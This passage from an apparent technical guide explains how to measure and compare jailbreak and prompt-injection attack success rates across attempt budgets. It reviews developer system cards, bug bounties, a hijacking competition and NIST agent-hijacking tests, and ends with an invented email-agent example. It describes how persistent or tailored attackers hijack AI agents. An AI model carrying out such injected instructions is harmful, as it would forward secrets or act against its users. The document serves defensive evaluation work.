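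The cause is less clear because the experiment gave Rewriting both fewer responses and one starting point instead of five. Each revision builds on the one before, so a single search may get stuck where five would not. The experiment can't show how much of the 82-point swing came from each change.

The revised budgets still weren't equal. Rewriting uses the target model to prepare its inputs, and the rules He and colleagues use would count those extra responses as target calls. Rewriting therefore lost despite having more access to the model.

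Changing only the number of attempts can also reverse a ranking, as He and colleagues found when they compared results at 5 and 100 target calls. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that re-implements published attacks, runs each one at the budget its own paper used. This is a sensible way to check whether a published result holds up, and the benchmark also plots success against token use. But its success rates don't show which of two attacks would be stronger with the same number of attempts.

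### Repairing the comparison from logs

If both teams logged every attempt, an evaluator can use the unbiased formula to recompute both success rates at the same k. That k can't exceed the number of attempts per goal in the shorter log. If one log has 392 responses per goal and the other has 50, the evaluator can compare them at any k up to 50. If the shorter log has only one response per goal, someone has to run more attempts to compare them at a larger k. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run their own experiments because the existing logs weren't detailed enough.

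The count should include attempts made while choosing the attack, unless the attacker in the profile would copy a finished one. Maple and colleagues point out that readers can't tell from a single best rate whether most variants of an attack work or whether it took a long search to find one that does.

The evaluator should then plot both rates against k, because a comparison at one budget may not hold at another. *Planning In Natural Language Improves LLM Search For Code Generation* (2024) gives an example with two sets of three problems. The chances of success per attempt are 0.1%, 70% and 90% in the first set, and 5%, 10% and 25% in the second. If these were goals for an attacker, the first set would have an ASR@1 of 53% and the second only 13%. By 11 attempts the second set has overtaken the first, and at 100 attempts the first is at 70% and the second at 99.8%. The first set has two easy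 goals and one that is nearly impossible, so extra attempts soon add little.

Two curves can also cross more than once. Suppose attempts against Model E succeed 90% of the time on 40% of goals and 0.5% of the time on the rest, while attempts against Model F succeed 10% of the time on 60% of goals and never on the rest.

| Attempts per goal | Model E | Model F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 6% |
| 20 | 46% | 53% |
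| 1,000 | 99.6% | 60% |

An evaluator who checked only 1 and 1,000 attempts would conclude that Model F is always safer, but it is more vulnerable than Model E from 13 to 80 attempts. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) proves a limit on how many times two models' ranking can reverse. For any rate x, each model has some share of goals with per-attempt success rates of x or less. The model with the larger share may change as x rises from 0 to 100%, and the ASR curves can't cross more times than the larger share switches models. For Models E and F it switches twice, so their curves can cross at most twice.

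### Testing whether a difference is real

Once both success rates use the same k, the evaluator needs to check whether chance could explain the gap between them. *A methodological analysis of prompt perturbations* (2025) reviewed jailbreak papers from the previous three years that report attack success rates, and found that only about 5% included statistical tests of how much the rates vary.

The test should resample goals, as for a single ASR, but keep the two systems' results for each goal together. If a goal is drawn twice in a resample, both systems' logs for it count twice. The evaluator recomputes the difference between the systems for each resample and checks whether the middle 95% of the differences excludes zero.

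Pairing the results by goal matters because a goal that is hard for one system tends to be hard for the other. Suppose one attack achieves 50 goals out of 100 and another achieves 40 of those 50 and no others. If the results are treated as separate samples, the ten-point difference has a margin of error of about ±14 points, so it could easily be chance. Pairing reduces the margin to about ±6 points, which puts the first attack clearly ahead.

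A crossing is harder to establish than a difference at one budget, because the evaluator has to show that one side is ahead at a small k and behind at a larger one. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* (Yang, 2026) develops a test that puts a band around the whole curve of differences, wide enough to contain the entire true curve 95% of the time. A crossing counts only if the band is entirely above zero at some k and entirely below it at a larger one. Separate error bars at each k can't show a crossing, because neighbouring points come from the same attempts and their errors are almost identical.

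Yang applied the test to nine public models trained further with reinforcement learning, comparing each with its original version on 1,000 mathematics problems. At the usual limits on response length, six of the nine pairs of curves visibly crossed. Only one crossing passed the test, narrowly, and it no longer passed after a correction for testing several pairs.

The length limit itself made the budgets unequal. At 8,000 tokens, one original model hit the limit in 31% of its responses, compared with 12% for its retrained version, and the curves didn't cross. At 32,000 tokens they crossed, and the crossing passed the test. A short limit could distort a jailbreak comparison in the same way if one model tends to write a long preamble before the harmful part of its answer.

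Adding goals helps detect small differences much more than adding attempts per goal. In one of Yang's simulations, a test with about a million responses detected a real loss at larger budgets 88% of the time when the responses were spread over 4,000 problems, but 49% of the time when they were spread over 1,000. Extra attempts reduce the noise within each problem but not the differences between problems. Jailbreak studies often use only 50 to 200 goals, which is enough to confirm only large crossings.

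### When only one figure is available

Without logs, a reader can still work out what a published figure implies at another budget. Suppose a developer reports a single-attempt rate r, averaged over goals. If each goal has a fixed chance of success and attempts are independent, then

r ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − r)^k

For r = 5% and k = 20, the range is 5% to 64%. The true figure within that range depends on how unevenly the risk is spread across goals.

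| How an average rate of 5% is spread | ASR@20 |
|---|---|
| 5% of goals always succeed and the rest never do | 5% |
| 10% of goals succeed half the time and the rest never do | 10% |
| Half the goals succeed 10% of the time and the rest never do | 44% |
| Every goal succeeds 5% of the time | 64% |

The lower bound holds because further attempts can't undo a success. The upper bound follows from Jensen's inequality because each extra percentage point of per-attempt risk adds less to a goal's chance of success within k attempts than the point before it. Moving risk from one goal to another that is already at least as risky therefore lowers the average chance, ASR@k, which is highest when all goals are equally risky.

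The bounds also work in reverse. If the published figure is an ASR@k of s, then

1 − (1 − s)^(1/k) ≤ ASR@1 ≤ s

An ASR@20 of 64% could therefore come from a single-attempt rate anywhere between 5% and 64%. *Why Attack Success Rate (ASR) Isn't Comparable Across Jailbreak Papers*, an article by the red-teaming software company Promptfoo, uses the formula for the lower bound as an approximate conversion to a per-attempt rate, and states the assumption that all attempts have the same chance of success. Goals nearly always differ in difficulty, so the true average is usually higher than the converted rate.

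To compare any two budgets, with j smaller than k, the rule is

ASR@j ≤ ASR@k ≤ 1 − (1 − ASR@j)^(k/j)

Given these bounds, either attack could score higher at either budget, so the 89% and 31% are little help in comparing the two. With one response per goal, the attack that scored 89% could have scored anything from well under 1% to 89%. With 392 responses, GCG could have scored anything from 31% to almost 100%.

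But the bounds do settle a comparison when the higher success rate comes from the smaller budget. Suppose attackers achieve 70% of goals on one model with 10 attempts per goal, and 40% of the same goals on another with 100. The first model's rate is at least 70% with 10 or more attempts, and the second's is at most 40% with 100 or fewer. The first model is therefore more vulnerable at every budget from 10 to 100 attempts, however the risk is spread, provided the judges in both tests were equally accurate and the gap is larger than chance would explain.

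The results from Nguyen and colleagues offer a rough check on the bounds. DeepInception achieved 32% with one response, which implies between 32% and 85% with five. Its actual result with five was 66%. A single Rewriting search achieved 16%, so five independent copies should achieve between 16% and 58%. The five-search version achieved 64%, slightly more than the upper bound. With only 50 goals this could be chance, but the five searches also began from different starting points, so they weren't simple repetitions.

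The upper bound can be far too low when attempts are deliberately varied, as in Goodfellow's example, where each attack defeats a different item. The only upper limit that holds for any mixture of attempts is k times their average success rate, which is 100% in that example.

An attacker who learns between attempts can also exceed a bound calculated from a published success rate. *Beyond Indistinguishability* (2026), a paper on extracting training data from language models, proves that n adaptive attempts succeed with probability at most 1 − (1 − p)^n, where p is the highest chance of success that any single attempt could have. A published success rate can't be used as p because it is the average for one method, and the attacker may find a better one.

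Sampling error widens the range. If the 5% comes from 5 successes on 100 goals, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 11%, and the range for 20 attempts grows from 5%–64% to roughly 2%–91%. Publishing a result for a second attempt budget narrows the range. Given only a single-attempt rate of 5%, ASR@100 could be anywhere from 5% to 99%, but if the developer also reports an ASR@20 of 20%, ASR@100 must lie between 20% and 67%.

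## Reading the figures that developers and institutes publish

When an AI company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, a document describing its tests and their results. Recent cards often include attack success rates, with the number of attempts in a caption. They are less clear about what kind of attacker would behave as the test did, so readers have to work that out.

### Opus 4.5 and its hundred attempts

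The best-known figures on how attack success rises with repeated attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred.

According to Anthropic's system card, the security company Gray Swan tested Opus 4.5 with the ART benchmark, a collection of attacks that thousands of expert red teamers had written in its online arena and that had worked on several models. The test most closely resembles an attack by someone who works through a list of proven attacks without changing them. Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the hundred attempts were all different or included repeats. It warns that determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses would probably do better.

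The 63% also seems to combine two threats. Anthropic published one chart for indirect prompt injection and another that added jailbreaks and direct injection, where the attacker is the user. The 63% almost certainly comes from the second chart. In its February 2026 card for Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported only the indirect attacks, after correcting some grading errors, and gave an attack success rate of 16.5% against Opus 4.5 at a hundred attempts. A company that worries about malicious emails reaching its assistant should therefore use the 16.5%.

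Even that figure comes from only 19 scenarios, so each accounts for about five percentage points. Opus 4.6 scored 14.8% normally and 21.7% with extended thinking, which lets the model reason at length before it acts. That gap amounts to little more than one scenario.

VentureBeat attributed the 4.7%, 33.6% and 63% figures to coding, but Anthropic's coding results for Opus 4.5 came from a separate test and were much lower. With extended thinking, 0.3% of single attempts succeeded, and attackers achieved 10% of goals within 200 attempts.

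### What the shortfall reveals

If every attempt had the same 4.7% chance of success on every goal, attackers would achieve 38% of goals with ten attempts and 99% with a hundred. These figures are upper bounds for repeated, independent attempts. The reported rate is close to the bound at ten attempts (33.6%) but far below it at a hundred (63%), so some goals must be much harder than others.

The three figures fit a simple pattern almost perfectly. If each attempt had a 7.5% chance of success on 63% of the goals and no chance on the rest, the success rates would be 4.7%, 34.1% and 63.0%.

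The published figures fit another pattern just as well. Suppose each attempt has a 7.8% chance of success on 60% of the goals and a 0.08% chance on the other 40%. The success rates would then be 4.7% after one attempt, 33.7% after ten and 63.1% after a hundred. After a thousand attempts, the first pattern still gives 63%, but the second gives 82%. Readers can't tell from the published figures whether the remaining goals are safe or just slow to break.

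The table makes the same comparison for several other tests, which the following sections describe. In the tests with 200 attempts, the attacker was software that had learned from earlier attempts, so the last column is only a reference point for those tests rather than a strict limit.

| Model and test | Single-attempt rate | Larger budget | Goals achieved | If all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
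| Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Nearly 100% |
| Opus 4.8, indirect injection | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, indirect injection | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect injection | 3.1% | 15 | 20.0% | 38% |
| Opus 5, coding | 0.56% | 200 | 32.5% | 67% |
| Opus 5, graphical interface | 0.54% | 200 | 7.1% | 66% |

### A zero that depended on the attacker

Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 breaks the results down by surface, the kind of work the agent is doing. In coding, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts per goal. On a graphical interface, where the model operates a computer through its screen, 17.8% of single attempts succeeded and attackers achieved 78.6% of goals within 200 attempts. Anthropic's additional safeguards, which try to detect injected instructions, reduced these rates to 9.7% and 57.1%. All the figures for the graphical interface are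 with extended thinking.

The tests on the two surfaces used different attackers, although VentureBeat described them as the same attack moved from one surface to the other. Both attackers were versions of Shade, Gray Swan's attack software, which improves through search, training and human advice. Opus 4.5 with extended thinking had resisted every attempt by the original version on the graphical interface, so Anthropic asked Gray Swan for a stronger one. The original version also had a 0% success rate at 200 attempts against Opus 4.6 with extended thinking. The change of attacker may therefore explain most of the apparent difference between the surfaces.

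Opus 4.5 is an even clearer example. With extended thinking and no safeguards, the attack success rate on the graphical interface at 200 attempts was 0% for the first attacker and 78.6% for the second. A reader who saw only the first result could easily have concluded that the model was immune to persistent attackers.

The test was probably also small. Anthropic's later tests on this surface used 14 scenarios, and both percentages fit that number, since 78.6% is 11 out of 14 and the rate with safeguards, 57.1%, is 8 out of 14. If the earlier test also used 14, the 95% interval around the 78.6% rate for similar scenarios runs from about 52% to 92%.

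The 17.8% in the "1 attempt" column must be an average over many attempts, because a single attempt at each of 14 goals could give 14.3% or 21.4% but nothing in between. The many attempts were presumably the ones the attacker made as it refined its approach, so the figure may overstate how often a newcomer's first attempt would succeed.

Anthropic expects lower rates in real deployments because the test attacker was optimised against Claude, the model could always find the injected text, and the scenarios were simplified. These conditions resemble an attack by a well-funded team that can practise on a copy of the target, which few attackers can do.

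### Opus 5 and its weak scenarios

By the time of Opus 5, Claude models had done so well on the ART benchmark that their scores barely differed. Anthropic replaced it with Gray Swan's indirect prompt injection (IPI) benchmark, which contains 1,130 attacks on 28 scenarios and builds on the hijacking competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran. Opus 5 scored 0.2% with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Because the benchmark and the largest number of attempts both changed, the fall from 63% to 2.0% doesn't measure progress between Opus 4.5 and Opus 5. Opus 5 can be fairly compared with Opus 4.8, which scored 0.5% and 5.5% on the same benchmark.

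A rate of 0.2% over 1,130 attacks amounts to two or three successes if the testers sent each attack once. Anthropic doesn't state how many times they sent each one.

The 2.0% could easily come from a single scenario. Suppose attacks succeed 5.6% of the time in one scenario and never in the other 27. The average success rate would then be 0.2% with one attempt and 2.1% with 15, but an attacker targeting the weak scenario would have a 58% chance of succeeding within 15 attempts. (Two weak scenarios would also fit, given how much the published figures are rounded.) A business whose use of the model resembles the weak scenario therefore can't rely much on an average over scenarios.

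For the tests with Shade, Anthropic reports both the share of attempts that succeeded and the number of scenarios broken. With thinking on and safeguards off, attackers succeeded in 0.56% of attempts in coding and 0.54% on the graphical interface. But they broke 13 of 40 coding scenarios and only 1 of 14 on the graphical interface. About 7.5% of attempts worked in that one scenario, which accounted for all 15 or so successes on the graphical interface, so an attacker who wanted that outcome could expect to need about 13 attempts.

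The number of broken scenarios is quite noisy when successes are this rare. For Claude Mythos 5 in coding, adding the safeguards reduced successful attempts from 0.45% to 0.41% but raised the number of broken scenarios from 8 to 11. The safeguards probably didn't make any scenario easier to attack, and the few dozen successes just happened to be spread across more scenarios.

Anthropic calls the threat model behind these tests "deliberately permissive". The attacker gets many attempts and can optimise against the test scenarios, while real attackers usually don't know the details of a deployment and risk detection when they retry. This is reasonable, but the coding test was less permissive than the description suggests. Gray Swan trained the attacker on earlier models and then transferred it to Opus 5, so the results over 200 attempts don't show what the attacker could do after practising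 on Opus 5 itself.

### The browser figures

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* bases its headline on another zero result. Attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 browser scenarios, and none succeeded against Anthropic's strongest safeguards, called auto mode. By the 3/n rule, up to about 2.3% of similar scenarios could still be vulnerable to an attacker with the same budget. Without safeguards, 3.7% of attempts succeeded, and attackers succeeded at least once in 11 of the 129 scenarios.

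Anthropic ran the test in Claude Cowork, which always has some protection against injected instructions. Auto mode is optional, though, so the risk to a user without it presumably lies somewhere between the two results.

Anthropic's browser test for Opus 4.5 reports the percentage of all attacks the model encountered that succeeded. This is a per-attempt average, not ASR@100, even though an adaptive attacker had 100 attempts per environment. The number of attempts only determines how much data went into the average. Anthropic later reported both per-attempt and per-scenario rates, with ten attempts per scenario. For Opus 4.5 with extended thinking and no safeguards, 6.4% of attempts succeeded, and at least one attempt succeeded in 18.8% of scenarios.

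The number of scenarios also limits what a reader can learn about particular harms. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), an independent study, tested Claude Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. It used four families of automated attack and rechecked every apparent success. It made hundreds of thousands of attempts in total, which averages to dozens per request, or at most a hundred or so. This design is much better for finding weak categories than a test of 14 or 28 scenarios, though it allows fewer attempts per goal than Shade's 200.

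### What OpenAI, Google and Meta publish

OpenAI uses at least three rules in its 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra, and each implies a different attacker.

The first test measures the share of prompts Astra refuses from a fixed set that attacker models wrote to jailbreak earlier GPT models. This represents someone who copies an old jailbreak and tries it once. Older models did worse, as OpenAI expected, because the prompts were designed to defeat them. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI hadn't used in training, which helps show whether Astra learned to resist more than one attacker's style.

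The second test uses attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to the model's answers. OpenAI reports the defender's success rate over n attempts, counting a success only if the model gave no unsafe help in any of them. This rate equals 1 − ASR@n and is the right measure for a persistent user. Each attempt seems to be a whole conversation, so it probably takes the attacker more effort than an attempt in most other tests.

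The third test covers indirect prompt injection. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for its predecessor. The improvement is clearer in the attack success rate, which fell eighteenfold, from 3.77% to 0.21%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives the same 3.77% for GPT-5.6 Sol and notes that it is a share of attempts, not the probability of a breach in real use. The new rate is a suitable measure for an attacker who plants one instruction where many agents will read it. If an attacker makes 100 independent attempts at one goal, an average rate of 0.21% is compatible with a chance of at least one success anywhere from 0.21% to 19%.

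OpenAI also published results from Gray Swan's IPI benchmark, where attackers succeeded against Astra 8.5% of the time within 15 attempts. This isn't directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5, because OpenAI used a larger collection of 1,810 attacks that seems to be harder to resist. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol 27.0% of the time with that collection, compared with 20.0% in Anthropic's card. Opus 5 might well still do better than Astra on those attacks, but its figure would probably be above 2.0%. OpenAI also tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic tested Opus 5 without its additional ones.

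Within Anthropic's card, the comparison with Sol is stronger. Attackers succeeded against Sol 3.1% of the time with a single attempt, a higher rate than they achieved against Opus 5 with 15 attempts. Opus 5 therefore ranks as more resistant than Sol to this collection of attacks under any assumption about how the risk is spread.

OpenAI says it relies on several layers of protection because severe harm requires a chain of successful steps. In its card for GPT-5.6, it describes safeguards along the whole chain, including systems that look for unsafe patterns across conversations. The argument is sound only if something limits retries. Suppose a plan needs ten answers and each attempt to get one has an independent 50% chance of success. An attacker who gets one attempt per answer has about a 0.1% chance of completing the plan, while an attacker who gets ten attempts per answer has a 99% chance.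 The systems that look for patterns across conversations may therefore matter more than the refusal rate at any one step.

Results can also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared in November. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reports that it adjusted both new models' refusal boundaries after finding that they had become less resistant to jailbreaks. Figures for GPT-6 Astra therefore shouldn't be used for GPT-6.2 Astra.

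Google has tended to report changes instead of rates. Its model card for Gemini 3 Pro (2025) gives automated content-safety results relative to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google explains that it keeps improving its tests, so results from different cards aren't comparable. That is a good reason not to compare cards, but it doesn't explain why Google leaves out the rates. Without a starting rate, readers can't estimate how likely even one attempt is to succeed. Google's researchers have been more forthcoming in papers. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that defences must be tested against attacks that adapt to them.

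Anthropic includes Gemini 3.1 Pro's result on the IPI benchmark in its card but warns that it isn't directly comparable with the other models' results. Gemini 3.1 Pro was a target in the competition that supplied the attacks, so some of those attacks had already succeeded against it.

Meta has put more emphasis on agent design. In *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), it argued that nobody can yet reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, and so advised against letting an unsupervised agent combine three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching private data or sensitive systems, and changing things or communicating with the outside world. This limits the damage from a successful attack, so it depends less on an accurate estimate of k. A product that needs all three abilities still needs a measured attack success rate. In Anthropic's card, attackers succeeded against Meta's Muse Spark 16.5%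 of the time within 15 attempts, the lowest rate for any model not made by Anthropic.

### Hours of expert work

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) compares two models released six months apart. The experts needed about 10 minutes to find one for biological misuse on the first model and more than 7 hours on the second, roughly 40 times as long.

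This is a work factor in the traditional sense, and it is easier to grasp than a percentage because anyone can picture a skilled person working for 7 hours. It suits an evaluator whose main concern is a funded team. The increase is far too large to come from rounding or a slightly different judge.

This is only one comparison between two models. Another team might have been faster on the second model or slower on the first, and discovery times can vary enormously with luck. The reported hours also come from specialists who break AI systems for a living, and a beginner might never succeed.

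A fortyfold improvement also sounds more reassuring than 7 hours. The Common Criteria scale gives no points for time to an attack that takes up to a day, so both models would get the same score for time. The institute reported finding universal jailbreaks in every system it tested. The improvement would deter people who give up after an hour, but probably not anyone planning a biological attack.

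### Bug bounties

A bug bounty pays outsiders to find weaknesses, and its organisers often report the total time participants spent. In the bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more on Anthropic's prototype safeguards, and none found a universal jailbreak. If participants found such jailbreaks at a constant rate per hour, the 3/n rule would put that rate at no more than about one per 1,000 hours.

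The rate probably isn't constant. The average participant spent about 16 hours, and presumably used the first few to learn how the system behaved. The result is good evidence about people who can spare a couple of working days. It is much weaker evidence about one person who works on the problem full-time for a year and a half, even though that also comes to about 3,000 hours.

The bounty's 3,000 hours cover unsuccessful searches, which Cunningham and colleagues left out of their average discovery times. That makes the 3,000-hour figure more useful for estimating how much work an attacker should expect.

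Anthropic's earlier system cards also included live bounties in which people attacked the newest model directly. The bounty for Opus 5 was still being set up when its card appeared. Until there are results, the IPI figures show only how Opus 5 handles attacks developed against other models, not what skilled people can do when they target it directly.

A jailbreak announced online is harder to interpret. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied it was a real jailbreak. Even if the claim is correct, it shows only that a jailbreak is possible. To estimate the risk, a reader would also need to know how many people tried, how long they spent, and what counted as a success.

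### Why a competition's rate describes its entrants

In the hijacking competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, 3.2% of about 272,000 attempts succeeded. Neither that rate nor the rate for any one model is the chance that a particular person will succeed.

An overall success rate weights each entrant by the number of attempts they made. Suppose one expert makes 50 attempts and succeeds in 20% of them, while ten beginners each make 500 attempts and succeed in 1%. Together they succeed in 60 of 5,050 attempts, or 1.2%. That is close to the beginners' rate, though the expert is the one a defender should worry about. If the beginners each stopped after 50 attempts, the overall rate would rise to 2.7% without any change in the model or in anyone's skill.

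Entrants also choose which models to spend their time on, and this changes the overall success rate. Prizes may draw them to a model that nobody has broken, or they may collect easy successes on a weak one. To describe an individual attacker, the organisers would need to publish the distribution of success rates across entrants, and preferably how each entrant's rate changed with practice.

The single attempt behind Anthropic's 0.2% figure is also quite different from a typical competition attempt, because it is drawn from attacks that had already worked on several models.

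### NIST's agent-hijacking tests

In January 2025, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, a report that separates the effect of repeating an attack from the effect of the attacker's skill. The institute tested an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, using AgentDojo, a public collection of simulated tasks involving email, files, travel and banking.

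The strongest existing attack succeeded 11% of the time. Red teamers then developed new attacks for this model, and the best succeeded 81% of the time. An evaluator who used only the existing attacks would have reported about a seventh of the success rate that an attacker willing to tailor their approach could achieve.

Repetition made a smaller but still substantial difference, raising the average success rate from 57% with one attempt to 80% with 25. If all the tasks had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have succeeded almost every time, so nearly every attempt at a few of the tasks must have failed. An attacker who wanted one of those tasks done would have gained little from persistence.

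These results are for an old model and shouldn't be read as a measure of current risk. The design is still worth copying because it gives separate figures for an attacker who reuses public attacks, one who tailors an attack, and one who also retries. Most system cards vary the number of attempts but keep the attacker's skill fixed.

### The attacker behind each figure

| Report | Rule | Budget | Implied attacker | What is missing |
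|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 4.5, ART benchmark | At least one success per goal | 1, 10 or 100 attempts | Someone working through a list of proven attacks | Adaptation to the model |
| Anthropic, Opus 4.6, graphical interface | Single-attempt rate, and at least one success per goal | 1 or 200 attempts | Funded team with trained attack software and a copy of the target | Detection, bans and a larger set of scenarios |
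| Anthropic, Opus 5, IPI benchmark | At least one success, averaged over scenarios | 1, 10 or 15 attempts | Someone trying a few attacks that worked on other models | Results for each scenario, and larger budgets |
| Anthropic, Opus 5, browser | Share of attempts, and scenarios broken | 10 attempts per scenario | Third party with professionally written attacks | A result for Cowork users without auto mode |
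| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, fixed jailbreaks | Share of prompts refused | 1 attempt | Someone who copies an old jailbreak | Retries and new attacks |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, conversations | No success in any of n attempts | n attempts | Persistent user who adapts | Time, cost and the effect of bans |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra, internal injection test | Share of attacks resisted | 1 attempt | Sender of one planted instruction to many agents | How successes are spread over goals |
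| UK AI Security Institute, universal jailbreaks | Expert time to a discovery | Until success | Specialist team | Variation between teams, and the time a copier needs |
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, bug bounty | Universal jailbreaks found | Over 3,000 hours among 183 people | Crowd of part-time attackers | One team working for months |
| Dziemian and colleagues, competition | Share of attempts | About 272,000 attempts by 464 people | The entrants as a group | Success rates for individual entrants |
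| NIST, agent hijacking | Average over tasks | 1 or 25 attempts | Skilled attacker who tailors an attack and repeats it | Current models, and budgets above 25 |

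## Writing the report: what to state, with a worked example

System cards usually give the number of attempts, but they seldom explain why the testers chose it or what kind of attacker would make that many. An evaluator who has settled those questions can put the answers on one page, next to the results.

The example in this section is invented. A company sells an assistant that reads its customers' email and can reply, forward messages and change the calendar. The threat is indirect prompt injection, in which an outsider sends an email containing instructions for the assistant. Testers listed 40 forbidden actions and sent 100 different emails to try to trigger each one, or 4,000 in total. For 24 actions, no email worked. For eight actions one email in the 100 worked, for six actions ten did, and for two actions fifty did.

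### A one-page form

| Line | What to state | Email agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker profile | Who attacks, what they can see and what they can spend | An outsider with one employee in mind, who never sees the agent's output and doesn't adapt |
| Goals and severity | Where the goals came from and how bad each would be | 40 actions from the company's own risk review: 10 severe, such as forwarding a password-reset code, and 30 minor, such as declining a meeting |
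| Attempt | What one attempt consists of, and what carries over to the next | One email and one run of the agent, on a fresh copy of the same inbox |
| Success | The rule, and who or what applies it | The agent carries out the action, whether or not it tells the user; software checks the mailbox |
| Aggregation rule | How attempts, goals and attack methods combine | At least one success per action, plain average over actions, one attack method |
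| Budget | The cap and the reason for it | 100 emails per action: five per working day for four weeks, after which the company assumes somebody would notice |
| Curve | ASR@k at several values of k, chosen before the test | 1, 10, 20, 50 and 100 |
| Uncertainty | A range, and what it covers | 95% range for other actions of the same kind, from resampling the 40 |
| Judge error | What people checked by hand | All 168 successes and 300 of the 3,832 failures |
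| Safeguards | Which ones were on, and their cost to honest users | Injection filter on, as for customers; the agent completes 93 of 100 ordinary tasks, compared with 96 without the filter |
| Extrapolation | Any figure beyond the tested budget, and the method behind it | None in the headline |

The success rule deserves more care than it usually gets. Nguyen and colleagues found that one of their eight attacks ranked first, at 96.0%, when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but last, at 2.7%, under a stricter AI judge that looked for specific and convincing answers. When they read 50 of this attack's responses from one model, 31 only restated the request. They also point out that the right definition depends on the harm, since instructions for a crime may have to be correct to be useful, while a harassing message does damage just by existing.

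An email agent is easier to judge because software can check whether the password-reset code left the mailbox. The evaluator still has to decide in advance how to count borderline cases. If the agent forwards the code and then tells the user, the company counts this as a success for the attacker, who already has the code. The hijacking competition described earlier usually required concealment as well, so its rule would give a lower attack success rate for the same behaviour.

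### From the counts to the figures

The average per-attempt rate is the number of successes divided by the number of attempts:

(8 × 1 + 6 × 10 + 2 × 50) / 4,000 = 168 / 4,000 = 4.2%

For ASR@10, the unbiased estimator gives each action a value based on its own count. An action with one success in 100 gets 10/100, or 10%. An action with ten successes gets 1 − C(90, 10)/C(100, 10), or 67.0%, and one with fifty gets 99.9%. The average over all 40 actions is

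(8 × 10% + 6 × 67.0% + 2 × 99.9%) / 40 = 17.0%

The testers made exactly 100 attempts at each action, so ASR@100 can be counted directly. At least one email worked for 16 of the 40 actions, or 40%.

The all-of-3 rate is the chance that three emails out of three succeed. For an action with ten successes, it is C(10, 3)/C(100, 3), or 120/161,700, which is 0.07%. For one with fifty, it is 19,600/161,700, or 12.1%. Actions with fewer than three successes get zero, so the average is

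(6 × 0.07% + 2 × 12.1%) / 40 = 0.6%

The same log gives the rest of the curve. The attack achieved two of the ten severe actions, each with a single success.

| Emails per action | All 40 actions | 95% range | 10 severe actions | 30 minor actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.2% | 1% to 8% | 0.2% | 5.5% |
| 10 | 17.0% | 8% to 27% | 2% | 22.1% |
| 20 | 22.6% | 12% to 34% | 4% | 28.8% |
| 50 | 30.0% | 18% to 43% | 10% | 36.7% |
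| 100 | 40.0% | 25% to 55% | 20% | 46.7% |

The split by severity shows that a single email almost never triggers a severe action, but a campaign of 100 emails is a hundred times as likely to trigger one. A company that published only the 4.2% would hide this difference, and one that published only the 40% would make severe actions look twice as easy to trigger as they were in the test.

The ranges are wide because there are only 40 actions. For the severe ones, two out of ten is compatible with anything from about 6% to 51% of similar actions. The 24 actions without a success aren't necessarily safe either, because by the 3/n rule the per-attempt success rate for any one of them could be as high as 3%.

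Even with 168 successes, a few judge errors could change ASR@100 substantially. The eight actions with one success each account for half of the 40% ASR@100. If all eight successes were judge errors, ASR@100 would fall to 20%, while the average per-attempt rate would fall only from 4.2% to 4.0%. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless run in 400 would produce about eight false successes in the 3,200 runs on the 32 hardest actions. The result for severe actions depends on two emails, so two people should read those transcripts independently.

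Missed successes are harder to rule out. Even if the reviewer reads 300 of the unflagged runs and finds no errors, up to 1% of all the unflagged runs, or about 38, could still be successes that the software missed. If those were spread over the 24 remaining actions, they would be enough to break every one. That many misses are unlikely when software can inspect the mailbox directly, but they would be a real concern with an AI judge.

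### Which figure answers which attacker

| Attacker | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sends one email to each of 10,000 people who use the agent | Per-attempt rate × recipients | 420 hijacks for an average action |
| Sends one employee ten emails in pursuit of one action | ASR@10 | 17.0% |
| Keeps this up for four weeks | ASR@100 | 40% |
| Needs the same action three times in a row | All-of-3 rate | 0.6% |
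| Will accept any of the 40 actions, and sends one email for each | Chance that at least one of the 40 works | 88% |

The first result is an average that hardly any attacker would get. The mass mailing would hijack about 5,000 assistants if the attacker chose one of the two weakest actions, about 100 if the attacker chose an action with one success in 100, and between 0 and 300 for any of the 24 others. The company should therefore also calculate the rate for the weakest actions, at least for its own use.

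The last result follows from the chance that all 40 emails fail. If they succeed or fail independently,

1 − 0.99^8 × 0.9^6 × 0.5^2 = 88%

This attacker sends fewer than half as many emails as the one with a four-week campaign but is more than twice as likely to succeed. But nearly all of those successes would be minor actions. One email for each of the ten severe actions would succeed only about 2% of the time.

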